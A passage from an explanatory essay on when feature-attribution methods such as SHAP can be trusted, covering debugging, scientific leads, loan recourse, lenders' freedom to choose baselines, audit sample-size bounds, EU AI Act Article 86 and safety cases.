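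The 2026 paper gives users a way to check whether they can trust a comparison of scores. In an additive model, all patients of the same age have the same score for age. If, in some region, the scores for each of d features have an average variance of at most v among patients with the same value of that feature, then an additive model can approximate the real one there with a mean squared error of at most d²v. The test is demanding, because with ten features even v = 0.0001 allows a typical error of 0.1, and the error for a particular patient can be larger.

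The explanation card for SHAP includes a more direct check, in which the provider varies the age of each person in the region, keeps everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as a band around the SHAP scores. A narrow band means the trend in the scores is close to the model's real response. In the misleading heart-disease example, the band is wide. To draw the band, the provider has to run the model on altered inputs, which also gives a curve of prediction against age for each patient. A doctor who wants to know how age affects one patient's prediction could look at that curve instead of the scores.

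### What is left for attributions to do

Attributions can still help when there are too many features to query one by one. A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so querying each one three times would take 9,216 runs of the model. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, the setting Bilodeau and colleagues used, scores all of them with 20 gradient calculations. The user can then query only the features with the largest scores.

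For small changes, screening with the plain gradient takes even less computation because it needs only one calculation and doesn't depend on a distant baseline. SHAP usually takes too much computation for screening unless the user knows something about the model's structure. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) shows that if no more than two features interact at a time, a feature's score is the average of the effect of switching it before all the others and the effect of switching it after them.

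SHAP may still be worth computing when features duplicate each other, as "superb" and "wonderful" do. A user who deletes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters, but would have reason to try deleting both after seeing their SHAP scores.

A false alarm in screening leads to a few unnecessary queries, but the user never checks a feature that the screen misses. Amoukou and Brunel find that neither Shapley values nor LIME can reliably detect locally important features. A user can estimate how many features a screen has missed by testing a random sample of the low-scoring ones. If none of 60 sampled features affects the output, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring features do. At three queries per feature, this takes 180 runs.

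A bank could check its recourse advice in a similar way. For 300 randomly chosen past applicants, it could divide the attribution score for income by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline, then check whether the sign matches how the model's output changes when income rises. If the sign were right every time, the bank could be 95% confident that it is wrong for fewer than 1% of similar applicants. This would be evidence about the bank's own model, which a general argument about trained networks can't provide. The bank would have to repeat the test after retraining. But a bank that can run this test can also run the model on the applicant's own file with a higher income and tell the applicant the result.

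## For which uses is the worst case the right standard?

Many people who receive attributions cannot run the model, and others don't need to be certain. A wrong score may waste ten minutes of a programmer's time, or it may keep an applicant from getting a loan. How strict the standard should be depends on who chose the model, how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone checks the score before acting on it.

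### Leads that someone will check

A developer debugging her own network chose the model and gains nothing from a misleading explanation. Suppose the network has 1,000 input features, ten of which cause a fault, and six of those ten are among the 50 features with the largest scores. If she tests those 50 directly, she finds six causes, whereas 50 features picked at random would include 0.5 causes on average. Ruling out each of the other 44 features takes a few runs of the model.

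The method in this example misses four causes out of ten, and on another network it might miss all of them. She would then have wasted 50 tests. The theorem isn't an objection to this use, because she concludes nothing from the scores alone.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such situations cooperative because the explanation's provider and recipient want the same thing. Examples include scientific discovery and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. Disagreement between methods does little harm here, because if SHAP and the gradient point to different features, the developer can test both.

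The same developer needs a stricter standard once she stops checking what the scores suggest. Suppose a hospital tag gets a low score and she concludes that the network ignores tags. If she is wrong, her procedure won't reveal the mistake before the product reaches patients.

A scientist who looks for hypotheses usually chooses the model too, but a false lead wastes more time, because testing it takes an experiment that may last months. The lead can be false because the score misdescribes the model or because the model is wrong about the world. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model trained on age and blood pressure but not on smoking. An attribution can only credit features that the model has, so it may point to age when smoking caused the disease.

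Scientists can catch the first kind of error before paying for an experiment by running the model on altered inputs, much as the myeloma team recomputed its hazard ratio. Only the experiment can reveal the second kind. If these checks follow, attributions only need to be usually right, or even just right more often than the scientist's own guesses. A paper that reports attributions as its result must meet a higher standard, because its readers will assume they have already been checked.

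### One model, many decisions

Suppose an attribution method gives the right direction for recourse on 95% of models and does no better than a coin toss on the other 5%. Someone uses it once to find out whether a higher income would help, without knowing which kind of model it is. The chance of a right answer is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%.

The alternative is to query the model directly five times, raising income by €1,000, €2,000 and so on up to €5,000. This gives the exact output for each amount, for any model.

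| | Attribution | Five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer for one applicant | 97.5% | 100% |
| Average number of wrong answers for 100,000 applicants to one bank | 2,500 | 0 |
| Wrong answers if the bank's model is one of the 5% | about 50,000 | 0 |

The bank will never see the average of 2,500 wrong answers. If its model is one of the 95%, nobody gets a wrong answer, and if it is one of the 5%, about half of the applicants do. A developer who uses the method on a hundred different networks will come across about five bad ones, and her checks will tend to expose them. The bank uses it on only one network, so all its applicants are affected if that network is a bad one. This is the best argument for a guarantee where one model decides many cases, even if nobody has acted in bad faith.

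Queries give less certain answers when the question covers a range of values. In the earlier example, five random queries could miss a small effect up to a third of the time. Ten queries would reduce that to at most 11%, whereas recomputing an exact attribution would give the same answer.

An applicant who can't query the model might still prefer a score that is right 97.5% of the time to no score. That is a fair point for the typical-case standard, but nobody has measured any figure like the 95% figure for trained networks. And if a higher income helps under 98% of lending models, the score is no better than assuming that it does.

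The 97.5% figure also depends on the bank's model being a random draw from the models used to test the method. It no longer applies if the bank has a reason to prefer one of the 5%.

### When the provider has something to gain

A lender that explains why it refused a loan has chosen the model, the attribution method and the baseline. If the explanation is wrong, it harms the applicant, who might save for two years and be refused again. She can check the explanation only by reapplying. She may also want to use it to contest the decision, so the lender has an incentive to give an explanation she can't contest. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context.

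Their main point is that the lender can influence the explanation without lying. The lender can choose among several defensible methods, the settings for each method, and many models that are about equally accurate. A method such as SHAP also requires a choice of baseline. Each choice changes the explanation, and no fact determines which choice is correct.

To illustrate the choice of baseline, suppose a model outputs income minus debt, in thousands of euros, and an applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 20.

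| Baseline | Average income | Average debt | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 40 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| applicants in the same trade | 31 | 8 | −1 | −12 |

Both rows contain correct SHAP scores. In the first, income and debt count equally against the applicant, and in the second, debt accounts for almost all of the negative score. Under either baseline, €1,000 more income would help the applicant exactly as much as €1,000 less debt.

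Bordt and colleagues also show how much explanations depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94% of test cases, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even where the predictions agreed. On a German credit dataset, they used a boosted tree to generate counterfactual explanations for a typical applicant, and fewer than half of these also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. Each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals, so a lender could choose which one to disclose.

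Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, so these differences don't show that any of them was false. Bordt and colleagues accept that different methods measure different things, but reply that this is what lets the lender choose among them. They don't measure how often a lender could reverse an explanation's message, and they offer no evidence that lenders do so. Günther and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that models can be built whose explanations always look harmless.

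Reputation may do little to keep lenders honest, because a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it. Bordt and colleagues think that explanations build trust between people because the exchange continues, so someone who gives false reasons eventually faces consequences.

The worst case has practical meaning for this use, because the theorem gives the sensitivity and specificity of the user's test when someone with opposing interests picks the model after seeing the test. A real lender also cares about accuracy and profit, so the true risk is lower, but how much lower depends on the lender, and the applicant can't find out.

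### What an auditor can find out

A regulator auditing a firm is in a similar position, because the firm chose both the model and the explanations. An undetected fault affects everyone the firm makes decisions about. The regulator's access determines what it can check.

If she can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the firm's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she selected. With access to the source code and training data, she could run stronger tests, such as retraining the model with other settings. She still couldn't determine which of several plausible explanations the firm should have given.

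An auditor who can't query the model sees only the decisions and explanations that real applicants received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how many of these she needs to estimate what share of the firm's explanations fail. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. One such explanation is "Refuse everyone aged 30 to 35 with less than $5,000 in the bank." An explanation fails if its rule disagrees with the model for at least a fraction γ of the people in the region.

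The answer depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Their upper bound on the sample an auditor needs is

n = Õ( 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²) )

where ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share, ε₁ is the relative leeway allowed in the threshold γ, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The second term has a simple origin. To measure a disagreement rate to within γε₁, the auditor needs about 1/(γε₁)² people from the region, and only a fraction λ of the people she samples belong to it.

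The lower bound holds for every auditor and nearly every population. There is always some model, with some set of explanations, for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if her sample is no larger than

c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the upper bound does.

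In absolute terms, the two bounds are far apart. With γ = 0.1, tolerances of 0.02 and regions that cover one person in 10,000, the upper bound is about 2.5 billion people before constants, while the lower bound is at most a few dozen once the proof's constants are included. So the theorems show how the difficulty grows as regions shrink, but they are much less informative about how large a sample a particular audit needs.

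The regions can shrink very fast as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one in 20,000 for ten features and one in 1.2 billion for twenty. They expect a similar problem with gradient explanations of images. For tabular data with few features, they think that Anchors, a method that looks for large regions, can give explanations that an auditor can check.

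SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores don't come with a region. This makes an audit harder, since one applicant's scores imply nothing definite about the next applicant. An auditor can still check that the output minus the sum of the scores is the same for every applicant, because by completeness it equals the average output. But a firm could pass this check by inventing the split between features and keeping the totals right.

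Worst-case and average results also differ in auditing. *XAudit* (2022), which studies how explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, has pessimistic worst-case results, but its experiments needed far fewer queries on average. That is encouraging for an auditor who trusts the explanations. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so its averages don't cover a firm that wants to mislead. The lower bound of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg is more relevant to such a firm, because the firm controls exactly what the bound allows to be unfavourable. They conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs access to more than decisions and explanations.

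### What Article 86 requires

European law now gives some people a right to an explanation. The official text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer, such as an employer, bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services, but the right excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides it.

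The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify and govern Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the postponed rules, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, points out that the Omnibus leaves other application dates alone. The Article 86 right therefore seems to have applied since August, but it may have little effect before December 2027 because it depends on a system counting as high-risk.

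Article 86 does not mention SHAP or any other method. In 2025, Günther and colleagues wrote that they find it "hard to imagine" that current local explanations are appropriate under the Act, because these explanations allow no tangible conclusion without a statement about the model. In their 2026 paper, they are more hopeful about explanation cards, which a system's provider could supply and a deployer could use to prepare the explanation for the person affected.

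*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) appears to disagree. It scores methods from 1 to 5 and ranks SHAP among the best on faithfulness and robustness, two criteria it derives from Article 86. But a ranking only compares methods with one another, so even the best may fall short of what the law requires.

A different objection is that the law does not require an account of the function. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a refused borrower needs a justification, meaning the relevant facts and rules and an argument connecting them to the decision. Nobody expects a judge to explain a decision by describing the neurons that fired in her brain. He also reports that courts applying the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, have not required companies to disclose enough for a person to recalculate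 their score. An Amsterdam appeal court asked only for the weights that a system gives to factors across all cases. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, an adviser to the EU's top court also wanted the reasons for the individual result.

Górski also thinks that Article 86 doesn't govern credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. His argument still applies to the other decisions on the list. If a human official decides by published rules and the model supplies one figure, explaining those rules and the figure's role might satisfy Article 86 without any attribution.

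This weakens the claim that the impossibility theorem makes compliance impossible. The theorem is still relevant, because Górski also wants the explanation to let the consumer take relevant action. Suppose a bank's letter tells an applicant that her income is too low. She will infer that a higher income would help. If the model's output falls as her income rises, the letter has misled her, however good the bank's legal argument. The bank needs to know how the function behaves near her application, though it doesn't need to disclose the whole function. SHAP scores alone don't guarantee that knowledge.

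Consumer advocates make the same point. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, adds that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything. An attribution method with a perfect guarantee could still fail that test. A bank is more likely to pass it by running the model on the applicant's file and reporting which changes would reverse the decision.

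### Systems that must not fail

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer who writes it usually chose the model and wants approval, so her interests may conflict with those of the people at risk. An error can kill people, and a check after the accident is too late to prevent those deaths.

Suppose the case has to establish that the chance of a vehicle's braking network responding to roadside advertisements is less than one in a million. The developer computes attributions, and the advertisements score close to zero. She has tested the method on 300 similar networks and found no errors, so she can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of such networks. That is an excellent record for finding leads. But it leaves a chance of up to 1% that the evidence is wrong, which is 10,000 times the risk she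 set out to exclude.

Attributions can help auditors look for failures, as they did with Redwood Research's injury classifier, but a low attribution score doesn't justify skipping a direct test.

To support the claim itself, she needs a guarantee that holds for this network on every relevant input. One way to get it is to choose a smaller model class. For example, if the network must brake harder as an obstacle gets closer, she can restrict its design so that the braking force never falls as the distance shrinks and all other inputs are held fixed. The guarantee then follows from the design, so she doesn't need to compute any attributions.
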